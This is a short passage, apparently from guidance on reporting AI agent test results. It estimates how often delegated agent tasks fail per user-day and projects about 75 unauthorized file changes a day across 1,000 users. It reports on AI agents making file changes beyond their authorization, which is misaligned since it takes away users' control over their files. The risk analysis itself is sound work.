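For a user who delegates five tasks a day, the risk of at least one failed trajectory per user-day is 1 − 0.994⁵, or about 3%, if the five trajectories fail independently, and 0.6% if they always fail together. The declaration should label the 3% as a calculation, because the test didn't follow any user for a day. The expected number of failing actions is 0.075 per user-day in both cases, so a company with 1,000 such users should expect about 75 unauthorized file changes a day.
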